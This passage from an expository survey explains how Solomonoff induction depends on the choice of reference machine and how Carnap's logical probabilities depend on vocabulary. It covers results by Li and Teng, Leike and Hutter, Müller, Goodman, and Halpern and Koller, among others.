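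Neural networks that learn to predict sequences are a different kind of approximation. If their training data come from many sources, each appearing in proportion to its prior weight, the network with the lowest possible log loss makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with that prior. If the weights came from a universal machine, this would be Solomonoff induction. Real networks have a higher loss than this minimum. Li and Teng use η for the excess, in bits per sequence averaged over the training data, and ask what happens when the test sources come from a different prior.

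When training and test use the same machine, the network's extra squared error, averaged over sources, is at most (ln 2)η. If training uses machine U and the test uses machine U′, the guarantee becomes

$$O(c + 4^{c}\,\eta)$$

where O hides a fixed multiplier and c is a number of bits by which no source's complexity on the two machines differs by more. The first term grows in proportion to c, as in Solomonoff's bound. The second is new and grows exponentially. Its 4 is two factors of 2 multiplied together. A source whose program is c bits shorter on U′ has $2^c$ times as much weight there, and the constants that make each machine's weights add up to 1 can differ by another factor of $2^c$.

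The shortfall has to be multiplied by this ratio because training barely penalises errors on rare sources. Li and Teng show this with a beginning of the data that has probability q under the training prior. They alter the ideal predictor so that, after this beginning, it guesses blindly at the next N digits of one particular continuation. This adds at most qN bits to the average training loss. If q is one in a million, 10,000 blind guesses add no more than a hundredth of a bit, which would be hard to notice. But on a source that always produces exactly this continuation, the predictor makes all 10,000 guesses, for a squared error of 2,500 units as counted in Solomonoff's bound.

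For c = 10, $4^c$ is about a million. For c = 300, in line with Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds of bits, it is more than $10^{180}$, and no achievable η could make the guarantee useful. With an exact Solomonoff predictor, the same 300 bits would add only about 104 units to the error bound. But $4^c$ is an upper limit on the damage. Li and Teng prove that the error on a single rare source can grow exponentially with its complexity, but they don't show that switching between two ordinary machines does nearly this much harm.

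The theorem also suggests a remedy. If half of the training sources come from U and half from U′, the ratio of a source's weight under the test prior to its weight under the training prior is at most 2, so a factor of 2 replaces $4^c$. This works only for machines that somebody thought of in advance.

According to Li and Teng, any predictor with a finite η relative to Solomonoff induction has a finite total error on every computable source. But for each computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence D on which the predictor's total error is infinite. So no computable predictor can have a finite η over infinite sequences, and these guarantees apply to real networks only for sequences up to some fixed length or for a narrower range of sources.

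Li and Teng's analysis is purely mathematical, but in 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on data from a universal machine. Young reports that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, predicted these data better than the other types, though they did worse on sequences of unfamiliar length. This is evidence that networks can learn to approximate a universal predictor, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose when the machine changes.

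### When the learner also has to act

A forecaster who only observes will see the same data whichever reference machine defines the prior. An agent's beliefs affect its actions, which in turn affect the data, so a bad prior can prevent the agent from making the observations that would correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study this problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, giving later rewards less weight. Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the value of a policy, a rule for choosing actions, lies between 0 and 1.

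One of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Every program on the reference machine starts with m extra bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions, flipping the action at step k if the k-th extra bit is 1. Under the prior, these bits are fair coin tosses, so the scrambled actions are equally random whatever the agent does. The agent therefore expects the same rewards from every policy, and its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior. The machine is strange because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

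Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, is more worrying because it needs so few bits. It uses any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and a trap environment that behaves as the original universal prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior puts a weight of 1/2 on the trap and ε/2 on the original prior, and some universal machine has this prior. With ε at 0.01, the odds in favour of the trap are 100 to 1. As long as the agent follows π, the trap and the original prior give every observation the same probability, so the odds never change. A deviation therefore has an expected value of at most 1/101, just under 0.01. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from following π, following π is its only optimal action.

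Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine with the dogmatic prior can imitate the original one with about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, which is 7 bits here. Those 7 bits raise Solomonoff's bound on total squared error by about 2.4. But while the agent follows π, it predicts its observations exactly as well with the dogmatic prior as it would have with the original. It is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently, and it never discovers this because it never departs from π.

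A dogmatic prior can make an agent do worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, the agent sticks to π because it expects a third of the maximum reward, which is much better than what it expects from the trap. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because it ignores the later rewards it could lose. *Bad Universal Priors* also examines a measure of intelligence that scores policies by their average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

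These machines are as artificial as the ones built to favour a single string, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But they show that nothing like the invariance theorem can hold for AIXI's behaviour, because a difference of a few bits can determine whether its policy is sensible or useless.

Some agents can recover from a bad prior. If an agent can always return to any situation it has left, and it looks further ahead over time, its behaviour approaches the best possible. Otherwise it has to explore more than its own beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a policy by Tor Lattimore whose average performance approaches the best achievable on every reference machine.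 To meet this standard, BayesExp must sometimes take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a real trap, because once no good options are left, even a poor result is the best achievable.

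## Can one reference machine be singled out as the right one?

Nobody has found a criterion for singling out one universal machine that doesn't depend on another choice, which in turn determines the machine selected. In the main proposals, that other choice is a family of machines, a set of weights, the order of a database or a unit of volume.

### Machines that are easy to imitate

The rigged machine V, which has a one-digit program for the 1,000-bit string s, needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary machine U, but U needs at least 999 bits to imitate V. One might therefore accept only a group of machines that can all imitate one another with short programs, which would exclude V from any group that contains U.

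But odd machines can also form a group of this kind. Let z be a string of a thousand zeros, and suppose its shortest program on U has 20 bits. Take a group of ordinary machines that includes U, and give each one a final step that swaps the two strings, so that it prints z instead of s and s instead of z. The interpreters keep the same lengths, because if machine C behaves like machine D after reading some string i, then C with the swap behaves like D with the swap after reading i. Yet on U with the swap, the shortest program for s has 20 bits and the shortest program for z has 1,000.

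U needs an interpreter of at least 980 bits to imitate its swapped counterpart, because the interpreter has to contain s in some form. The swapped machine needs an interpreter of exactly the same length to imitate U, because swapping twice restores the original machine. So comparing interpreter lengths between the two groups gives no reason to call one ordinary and the other odd.

### A random walk through the universal machines

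Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to weight each machine by how easily other machines can emulate it. He hoped to define a string's probability as the weighted average of its probabilities across all machines, so that machines contrived to favor particular strings would have little influence.

To find the weights, Müller looked at what happens after a universal machine reads a single bit. It then treats the rest of its input as some machine would treat a whole input, so each bit leads from one machine to another. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine. If both do, Müller tosses a fair coin to choose, and if only one does, he takes that one. Repeating this gives a random walk through the universal machines. From V the walk goes straight to U, because V can only print s after reading a 0. Going from U to V takes a particular run of at least 999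 bits, so it almost never happens. If, in the long run, the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine wherever it started, those shares would form a stationary distribution and could serve as the weights.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists over all universal machines. His proof uses a machine M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block consists entirely of zeros, M₁ runs U on whatever follows, and otherwise it goes on to the next block. Let M₂ be the machine that M₁ becomes after one block that isn't all zeros, M₃ the machine it becomes after two, and so on. Each of them is universal, since a block of zeros turns it into U. They are all different machines, because each prints a different number of ones if its input stops at once. From $M_i$, the next i bits take the walk to U with probability $2^{-i}$ and to $M_{i+1}$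 otherwise. The chance of never reaching U is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \cdots \approx 0.289$$

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has a nearly 30% chance of passing through an endless series of new machines and never returning. Because the walk can also reach M₁ from every universal machine, its long-run share of time at any given machine is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

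Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a string u resets every machine in the set to the same home machine wherever it appears in the input. If u has five bits, the walk has at least a 1 in 32 chance of returning to the home machine in any five steps. The home machine therefore gets a weight of at least 1/32, but someone had to choose both that machine and u. In any set with a stationary distribution, two machines that can imitate each other in 10 bits have weights within a factor of 1,024 of each other.

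The swap of s and z shows why no set can be the natural one. The swap is a renaming, which is a computable one-to-one relabelling of outputs. Renaming the outputs of every machine in a set leaves the walk unchanged, so if the original set has a stationary distribution, the renamed set has one too, with the same weights on the corresponding machines. Including all the renamed machines in a single set doesn't solve the problem, because every string would then have the same probability as infinitely many others, and that probability could only be zero.

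Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because describing objects with strings always involves a choice of names. For example, to find the complexity of the state of a gas, a physicist must first write the state as a string, and could list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them. Neth sets this form of language dependence aside. Müller's theorems cover only his own method, so he has argued but not proved that every other attempt must fail. His argument also doesn't show that the remaining ambiguity is large. A short program can put the velocities before the positions, so this renaming changes any complexity by only a few bits, while swapping s and z can change a complexity by 980 bits.

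### Averaging over machines

Someone who can't choose a machine could take a weighted average over all of them, but which theory ends up more probable can then depend on the weights. Theories A and B from the earlier example take 100 and 110 bits in language 1, and 108 and 103 bits in language 2. With equal weight on the two languages, the averaged prior odds are 8 to 1 for A. The data are 128 times as probable under B, so the posterior odds are 16 to 1 for B. If language 1 instead has 128 times the weight of language 2, the prior odds are 512 to 1 for A, and the same data give posterior odds of 4 to 1 for A.

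Young proves that something similar holds for universal machines in general. His method, hierarchical Solomonoff induction, starts with a hyperprior, which gives each universal machine U a weight H(U), and predicts with the average

$$P_H(x) = \sum_U H(U)\,M_U(x)$$

Besides showing that every such average is the prior of some universal machine, he proves the converse: the prior of any universal machine, however strange, is an average over all of them with suitable positive weights. To see why, call the strange prior ξ and let c be any average over all the machines. As a universal mixture, ξ gives some weight to every source that a program can approximate from below, and c is one of those sources. So we can split off a small part of ξ that consists of c:

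$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta c$$

If δ is small enough, the remainder ξ′ is also a universal mixture, so it is the prior of some universal machine. The right-hand side is then an average over all universal machines, with most of its weight on one of them. Averaging therefore doesn't exclude any prior, not even V's. Young infers that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, the definition of that class can't leave the weights arbitrary.

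The hierarchy does allow learning from many separate sequences. After each sequence, weight shifts toward the machines that gave it a higher probability. The hierarchy's total extra log loss, compared with the machine that generated the data, is at most $-\log_2$ of that machine's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, or 0.002 bits per sequence over 10,000 sequences. This is again a guarantee about prediction, and Young accepts that his method depends on the hyperprior just as ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on the machine.

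### One machine with a store of knowledge

People could also agree on a machine by convention, which would be harmless if the choice hardly mattered. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe a set-up in which the choice would matter much less, though they don't argue for a particular convention. They fix one universal machine and let its programs consult a store of everything the observer already knows, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. They call the machine and the store together the observer's information vantage point.

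With such a store, a description can be a pointer to stored data. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out and fewer to store as a compressed file, but a computer that can download it needs only a short command. Similarly, if the store contains an interpreter for another language, a program can use it by giving its address, so the translation constant falls from the length of the interpreter to roughly the length of the address.

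Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can have a much lower log loss than Solomonoff induction with the store only if its code contains information that the store lacks about the data. The rest of the difference is at most a constant that depends on the fixed machine. A predictor with next year's sports results in its code would do better, but nobody can write one.

The result is a good reason to worry less about the choice of machine when the aim is prediction, but it doesn't give two people the same prior, since their stores may differ. The order within a single store also matters. If the address of language 2's interpreter is 7 bits longer than that of language 1's, language 2 gets 1/128 as much weight, which was enough to reverse the conclusion about A and B. Ebtekar and colleagues note a related problem with the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary collection of every possible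 410-page book. Directions to a book there are generally as long as the book itself, unless the book has a special place in the library. They say they favour what is accessible to the observer, and don't claim to have found an absolute measure of simplicity.

### The universe as the machine

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes choosing the reference machine on physical grounds. It defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it, and makes a machine's prior probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda V}$, where V is now the machine's volume and λ is a constant. This deals with rigged machines, because a physical version of the machine that prints s would need room to store s, so the one-digit program would no longer make s simple.

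The constant λ determines how much a difference in volume counts, and there is no obvious way to choose its value. Özkural suggests that the unbiased value is 1, preferably with volume in Planck units, though he allows that a smaller value may be better for physical reasons. A cubic micrometre contains about $10^{86}$ Planck volumes. With λ at 1 in these units, a machine larger by a cubic micrometre is therefore less probable by a factor of e to the power of about $10^{86}$, and no realistic amount of evidence could make up for that. Özkural also offers six alternatives to volume, based on energy or on energy multiplied by time, and these need not rank messages in the same order.

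Müller's renaming problem also applies here, because someone has to decide which frequency of light stands for which symbol. The proposal seems circular for comparing theories of physics, since we would need the right physics to measure the complexity of its rivals. Özkural acknowledges that science does not yet have a complete description of the universe at its lowest level, and that problems on a larger scale would be infeasible without a memory bank of prior knowledge.

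### Accepting the dependence

A learner can't avoid the problem by having no preferences among hypotheses. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose we learn that an unknown function f returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. If every function had the same prior probability, each of the 19 possible values of f(0) would still have a probability of 1/19, so we would have learned nothing about f(0). Choosing a bias because it has worked before doesn't solve this, because predicting whether it will work again is a problem of the same kind.

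Solomonoff came to regard the prior's dependence on the reference machine as an advantage. According to Özkural, Solomonoff found a universal machine that he considered objective but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a necessary and desirable part of the method, and that the reference machine should encode what the learner already knew. A physicist's machine, for example, might have short programs for notions that have proved useful in physics. But we can't tell from the length of a program whether it reflects experience or prejudice.

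Rathmanner and Hutter suggest keeping the machine simple and putting existing knowledge in front of the data. If the knowledge is a string k and the observations so far are x, the learner predicts what comes after kx. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, and a long k can correct many of the machine's faults before the first real prediction, though not all of them. For example, a machine with a short program for "a million zeros, then ones" keeps its bias if k consists of half a million zeros. Young warns that joining separate records into one string can add information that was not in the records, for instance if someone has sorted them.

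A stricter policy is to believe only what holds on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) describes a theory that adopts this policy, Algorithmic Idealism, which Müller defends and McQueen disputes. In this theory, a person's state at each moment is a string of bits, and universal induction gives the chances of the next state. Only claims that don't depend on the machine count as predictions of the theory. One such claim is that after a long enough run of 1s, another 1 is almost certain. McQueen and Müller admit that there is no exact rule for how long is long enough, and compare this to physicists' use of approximations that are valid when some quantity is "small". The policy is too strict to be of much use for choosing between theories, because any finite preference for one theory over another reverses on some universal machine.

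### Occam's razor without program length

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, puts into Bayesian terms an argument meant to justify Occam's razor even if nobody can say which machine is right, and concludes that it has "no such justificatory force". The argument is that Solomonoff induction prefers simpler continuations of the data and its predictions converge on the truth, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. But the convergence proof needs only a mixture that gives the true source some positive weight. A mixture that gave a particular 1,000-bit theory more weight than a 10-bit one would converge too.

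The weights of infinitely many theories add up to at most 1, so most long descriptions must have very little weight under any reference machine. But the theories in any finite set can have weights in any order, and people only ever compare finitely many theories.

An earlier result in Sterkenburg's *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) makes the connection with program length look even more accidental. Suppose the machine's input comes from a biased coin that gives a 1 nine times in ten. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 0.35, and a program of a single 0 has a probability of only 0.1, so the longer program counts for more. Sterkenburg proves that the universal machines produce the same set of priors with this coin as with a fair one. Roughly, a machine can convert biased tosses into fair ones before using them, or the reverse. The result holds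 for any computable source of input bits that assigns probability zero to each individual infinite sequence.

We could restore the link by redefining a program's length as $-\log_2$ of its probability under the biased coin. But then every prior would favour short descriptions, because every prior corresponds to some code.

In Sterkenburg's view, the assumption that Solomonoff priors share is effectiveness, roughly that a program can at least approximate the source of the data. This is an assumption about the world, though a much weaker one than simplicity, and it has problems. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents the method as an attempt to meet two computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalisation of Putnam's construction to show that the attempt fails. Effectiveness also doesn't help choose between A and B, since a program can compute the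 predictions of either theory.

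## Why do Carnap's logical probabilities change with the vocabulary?

Carnap's logical probabilities change with the vocabulary because he divides probability equally among the patterns that the vocabulary can distinguish. Adding a predicate creates new patterns and so changes the shares, even if the predicate is irrelevant to the question. The prior comes from counting what the predicates can express, not from program length.

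In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Rudolf Carnap tried to extend deductive logic to uncertain inference. Evidence e entails a hypothesis h if h is true in every possible case in which e is true. Carnap wanted a number c(h, e), the degree of confirmation, for the share of those cases in which h is true. Two people with the same language and evidence would have to agree on this number, just as they have to agree on what the evidence entails.

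To measure such a share, we need a list of possible cases and a weight for each. Carnap's cases are state-descriptions, each of which specifies which primitive predicates apply to each individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a language with one predicate, B, and four individuals, which has $2^4 = 16$ state-descriptions. Giving all 16 the same weight amounts to the fair-coin prior, which keeps the probability that the next individual is B at 1/2 regardless of earlier observations.

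Carnap's measure m* avoids this by first grouping state-descriptions that differ only in which individuals have which properties. Each group is a structure-description, which gives the number of individuals of each kind but not their names. In the example there are five, for zero to four Bs, and they contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 state-descriptions. Each structure-description gets a probability of 1/5, which its members share equally. The state in which all four individuals are B therefore gets 1/5, while each of the six even splits gets only 1/30. Because m* favours uniform worlds in this way, people who use it can learn from experience. If the first three individuals turn out to be B, the state with a fourth B has prior probability 1/5 and the state without one has 1/20, so the fourth is B with probability 4/5.

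Carnap saw compelling reasons to treat all individuals alike, but he claimed none for giving structure-descriptions equal weight, and admitted that only its consequences could justify that choice.

### What an irrelevant predicate does

A language with p yes-or-no predicates divides individuals into $k = 2^p$ finest kinds. With the predicates F and G there are four: both F and G, F but not G, G but not F, and neither. The width w of a property is the number of these kinds that make it up, so F has a width of 2 here. If s of n observed individuals have the property, m* gives the next individual a probability of

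$$\frac{s+w}{n+k}$$

of having it too. Before any observations this is w/k, and after many it is close to the observed frequency s/n.

Now suppose ten individuals are all F, and nobody has recorded anything else about them:

| Primitive predicates | k | w | Probability that the next is F |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 11/12, or 0.917 |
| F, G | 4 | 2 | 12/14, or 0.857 |
| F, G, H | 8 | 4 | 14/18, or 0.778 |

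Neither the evidence nor the prediction involves G or H, but including them in the language lowers the probability. In a language with ten predicates, the probability would be about 0.505, so observing ten Fs in a row would barely have raised it from its initial value of 0.5.

With two individuals and F as the only predicate, there are three structure-descriptions (both are F, one is, neither is), each with a probability of 1/3. Adding a second predicate, G, raises the number to ten, again equally probable. Both individuals are F in three of them, just one is in four, and neither is in three. The probability that both are F therefore drops from 1/3 to 3/10, while the probability that a given individual is F stays at 1/2. The probability that the second individual is F, given that the first is, drops from 2/3 to 3/5. With each added predicate, the probability that just one individual is F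 rises further from 1/3 towards 1/2, the value it would have if all state-descriptions had equal weight.

The predictions get closer as evidence accumulates. After 1,000 Fs, the probability of another F is above 99% in all three languages. But the odds in its favour are 1,001 to 1 with one predicate and 251 to 1 with three. As we observe more Fs, the ratio between these odds approaches 4 rather than 1, which is a difference of two bits in log odds.

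Carnap had a good reason to let probabilities depend on widths. Laplace's older rule of succession gives any property a probability of (s+1)/(n+2), which is 1/2 before any observations. But each individual belongs to exactly one of the four kinds that F and G distinguish, so the probabilities of the four kinds should add up to 1, and under Laplace's rule they add up to 2. Widths remove this contradiction, but they depend on how many kinds the vocabulary distinguishes.

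In an infinite universe, m* gives a law such as "all swans are white" a probability of zero, however many white swans anyone has seen, so it can't rank rival laws by posterior probability. Carnap suggested ranking them by instance confirmation, the probability that the next individual will obey the law. If none of n individuals has violated it, this is $1 - w/(n+k)$, where w is now the width of "non-white swan". After ten individuals, instance confirmation is 13/14 if the language's only predicates are "swan" and "white", but 8/9 if it also has an irrelevant third predicate. Later logicians, beginning with Jaakko Hintikka in 1966, looked for measures that give laws a positive probability.

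Engineers still use priors that come from counting what a vocabulary can express. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (Saz and Fekri, 2026) describes a system that chooses which observations to send to self-driving vehicles. It gives the same prior probability to every constituent, which is a full statement of which kinds of individual exist and which do not. In a language with only one-place predicates and at least one individual, the prior probability that something is F then rises from 2/3 when F is the only predicate to 4/5 with one irrelevant predicate and 16/17 with two. In simulated traffic, the system's choices still worked better than a random selection of observations.

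### Moving the choice into a parameter

In 1952 Carnap published a whole family of rules, the λ-continuum:

$$\frac{s+\lambda\,w/k}{n+\lambda}$$

The parameter λ acts like a number of imaginary observations, of which a fraction w/k had the property. If λ is 0, the probability equals the observed frequency. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches w/k regardless of what is observed. Setting λ equal to k gives m*, so m* adds more imaginary observations whenever the vocabulary grows.

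If λ instead stays at 2 in every language, the probability after ten Fs is 11/12 in all three rows of the table, because w/k is always 1/2. With λ at 8, it is 14/18 in all three. The irrelevant predicates no longer matter, but someone has to choose λ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap at first compared choosing λ to choosing a car, which the owner keeps as long as it works well enough. He later preferred to base the choice on theoretical principles.

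The vocabulary can still affect w/k. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only predicate, w/k is 1/2. If the predicates are "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, seven of the eight kinds are colourful and w/k is 7/8. If λ is 2 and the first ten objects observed are colourless, the probability that the next one is colourful is 0.083 in the first vocabulary and 0.146 in the second.

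Carnap's last work on induction, published in 1980 after his death, offers a way round this problem by treating properties as regions of a space, such as the space of colours. One parameter measures the relative size of a region and replaces w/k. Another measures how similar two properties are, so that seeing orange things can make red ones more probable. The region for "colourful" has the same size whether the language has one word for it or three. But its size depends on how we measure the space. Wavelengths from 400 to 550 nanometres cover half of the range from 400 to 700 if we measure by wavelength, and about 64% if we measure by frequency.

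### Grue

Nelson Goodman's 1955 example leaves the number of predicates and their widths unchanged, so adjusting λ doesn't help. For some future time t, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. The definition of bleen swaps green and blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. If we expect the green pattern to continue, we predict that the first emerald examined after t will be green, but if we expect the grue pattern to continue, we predict that it will be blue.

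The predictions of Carnap's rule depend on which predicates the language contains. Suppose that every emerald is green or blue, and that the language has a single predicate. After ten green emeralds, m* gives odds of 11 to 1 that the first emerald after t will be green if the predicate is "green", and 11 to 1 that it will be blue if the predicate is "grue". Changing the predicate shifts the odds by a factor of 121, or about 7 bits.

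Collecting more emeralds before t widens the disagreement. After 1,000, the odds are 1,001 to 1 in opposite directions, a difference of about 20 bits. The two predictions begin to converge once t has passed, but someone who uses "grue" would need to see 1,000 more green emeralds to consider green and blue equally likely. The shift between theories A and B stayed at 15 bits because each theory gave the data a fixed probability. "The next emerald will be green" gives no fixed probability to the earlier emeralds, so here the language affects more than the prior odds.

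Carnap replied that inductive logic should only use languages whose primitive predicates are purely qualitative. "Grue" doesn't qualify because its definition mentions a time. His later work similarly distinguished predicates that only describe from mixed ones that also refer to a time or place.

Goodman answered that whether a predicate mentions a time depends on which predicates we take as primitive. If "grue" and "bleen" are the primitives, a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. This definition has the same form as the definition of "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue". Someone whose primitives are "grue" and "bleen" can therefore reject "green" for the reason Carnap gave for rejecting "grue".

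We can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue we also need to know whether t has passed. This may be a good reason to prefer "green", but it comes from how human eyes work, not from logic. Goodman's solution was to prefer entrenched predicates, those people have often used in past predictions, which makes induction depend explicitly on the history of a language.

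Carnap accepted in 1950 that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the grue problem is, for Carnap, a practical question about which language to adopt. On this view, we can use inductive logic to work out what the evidence supports within a language, but we need some other reason for choosing that language.

### Demands for invariance

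Wesley Salmon didn't accept this dependence. In 1961 he proposed a criterion of linguistic invariance, roughly that an inductive method must give the same answer when the evidence and hypothesis are translated into an equivalent language. He used it to defend a particular method, but Stephen Barker pointed out that this method also fails the criterion. Salmon proposed a modified method in 1963, and Halpern and Koller are unsure whether it succeeded.

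The λ-continuum shows how hard the criterion is to meet. With λ at 0, neither w nor k affects the probability, so irrelevant predicates and different definitions of "colourful" make no difference. But then, after ten green emeralds observed before t, the next emerald, observed after t, has probability 1 of being green and also probability 1 of being grue, which would make it blue.

Ian Hacking argued in 1969 that Carnap's systems shouldn't define c(h, e) for every pair of sentences, because sometimes e is irrelevant to h. He proposed a logic in which c(h, e) exists only when the evidence bears on the hypothesis, and showed how to construct versions of Carnap's systems within it that don't depend on the choice of primitives. The drawback is that many questions have no answer. The problem of choosing a language may also reappear as a problem of judging relevance, because someone still has to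 decide whether ten green emeralds are evidence about greenness or about grueness.

In their work on pure inductive logic, Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská study a weaker condition called language invariance. It requires that a probability assignment for one language can be extended to every larger language without changing the probability of any old sentence. Carnap's recipe for m* fails this condition because it gives 11/12 in one language and 12/14 in the next, while a rule with λ fixed at 2 satisfies it. However, language invariance covers only the addition of words, not translations that express an old word in new terms. Halpern and Koller mention that the maximum-entropy rule, which spreads probability as evenly as the available information allows, satisfies an earlier version of the condition. Yet this rule gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2 or 7/8, depending on which predicates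 are primitive.

### What full invariance leaves

Halpern and Koller prove that almost no inductive inference is possible if conclusions must be fully independent of the vocabulary. They study procedures that draw conclusions about probabilities from given information. Such a procedure is representation independent if its conclusions still hold after every faithful translation from one vocabulary to another. A translation is faithful if it preserves "and", "or" and "not", and neither adds nor removes logical consequences.

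Suppose all the information is certain, such as the fact that ten individuals are F. A representation-independent procedure can give probability 1 to any statement the information entails and probability 0 to any statement it rules out. For any other statement, such as "the eleventh individual is F", the procedure can only place the probability somewhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose a procedure's probabilities stay the same under faithful translation between vocabularies, and that with no information it gives "colourful" some probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Now take a vocabulary in which every object is exactly one of red, blue, green and colourless. We can faithfully translate "colourful" as "red", so red must have probability α, and the same goes for blue and green. We can also translate "colourful" as "red, blue or green", so this combination must have probability α too. But the three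 colours exclude one another, so their combined probability is 3α. Since 3α equals α only if α is 0, no such procedure exists.

The theorem doesn't cover information that is itself about probabilities. Halpern and Koller claimed a broader result in 1995, but Manfred Jaeger showed that it was wrong. For instance, a procedure that strengthens "the probability is at least 1/4" to "the probability is at least 1/3", and otherwise adds nothing, is representation independent, though it has no obvious use. Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent procedure can assume by default that unrelated statements are independent.

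They take these results as support for the view that choosing a language conveys real information about the world, but they also see a difficulty with it. If two agents have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, but have not yet made any observations, it seems unreasonable for them to disagree about the distance to a tree or to change their minds when they swap sensors.

As a compromise, Halpern and Koller suggest demanding invariance only under translations that someone considers reasonable. We might want the same answer when "colourful" becomes "red, blue or green", but not when "red" becomes "sparrow". They show that if two priors agree under a translation, they still agree after we update both on the same facts, so we only need to make the priors agree. For example, we could give "colourful" a probability of 1/2 and give red, blue and green 1/6 each. To apply this to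 grue, we would have to decide whether translating between "green" and "grue" is reasonable, which is what Carnap and Goodman disagreed about.

### Richer languages

A further question is whether the choice of primitives still matters in a language rich enough to define "green", "grue" and everything else that science needs. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir developed a framework for such languages in 1982. Each language consists of the language of arithmetic plus a finite number of empirical predicates. Their axioms give every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. If two sentences are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. The probability of "some number has property P" must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it.

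Gaifman and Snir prove that the probabilities of elementary empirical sentences, such as "object 5 is green", and of their combinations determine the probabilities of all other sentences. The axioms don't fix these probabilities, so they allow both a prior that treats green as m* does and one that treats grue that way. We can therefore state the disagreement between these priors in the richer language, but using that language doesn't resolve it.

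Gaifman and Snir also show that, as someone observes more objects, the probability of every sentence approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The guarantee doesn't cover sets of worlds to which the prior gives probability zero, and m* gives probability zero to the set of worlds where a given universal law holds.

A richer language also makes the probabilities harder to calculate. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines two conditions Hilary Putnam set for inductive logic: the language should be able to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. The paper shows that no prior satisfying Gaifman and Snir's axioms can be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. If one could be defined there, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski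 proved impossible.

Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem and proposed counting a prior as definable if its values on the elementary empirical sentences are. Mercier and colleagues object that this makes it pointless to include arithmetic, since those sentences contain almost none of it. They try weaker axioms, which drop the condition on limits and require a probability of 1 only for sentences that a standard set of arithmetical axioms can prove. Some priors that satisfy these weaker axioms are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce guesses that approach the right value, but nobody can tell how far off the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues prove that no prior that satisfies the weaker axioms is computable, and that no program can even approximate one steadily from below, as a program can for Solomonoff's M.

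## How do the primitives of a logical notation change a theory's length?

A theory in formal logic gets shorter if the notation has a primitive symbol for an idea that the theory uses often. How much shorter it gets depends mainly on whether the notation allows definitions. If it does, a missing primitive adds only one definition, however long the theory is. Otherwise, the added length can double with every extra fact the theory covers.

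### Ten statements and an exclusive "or"

The theory that an odd number of ten statements are true is very long in disjunctive normal form, a standard notation that can express any condition on the statements. A formula in this notation can only join clauses with "or", and each clause can only join literals (statements or their negations) with "and". For this theory, each clause must mention all ten statements. A clause that left one out would hold whether that statement was true or false, but changing one statement turns an odd number of truths into an even one. Each clause therefore describes just one of the 1,024 possible combinations. Half of these have an odd number of truths, so the theory takes 512 clauses of ten literals, or 5,120 literals.

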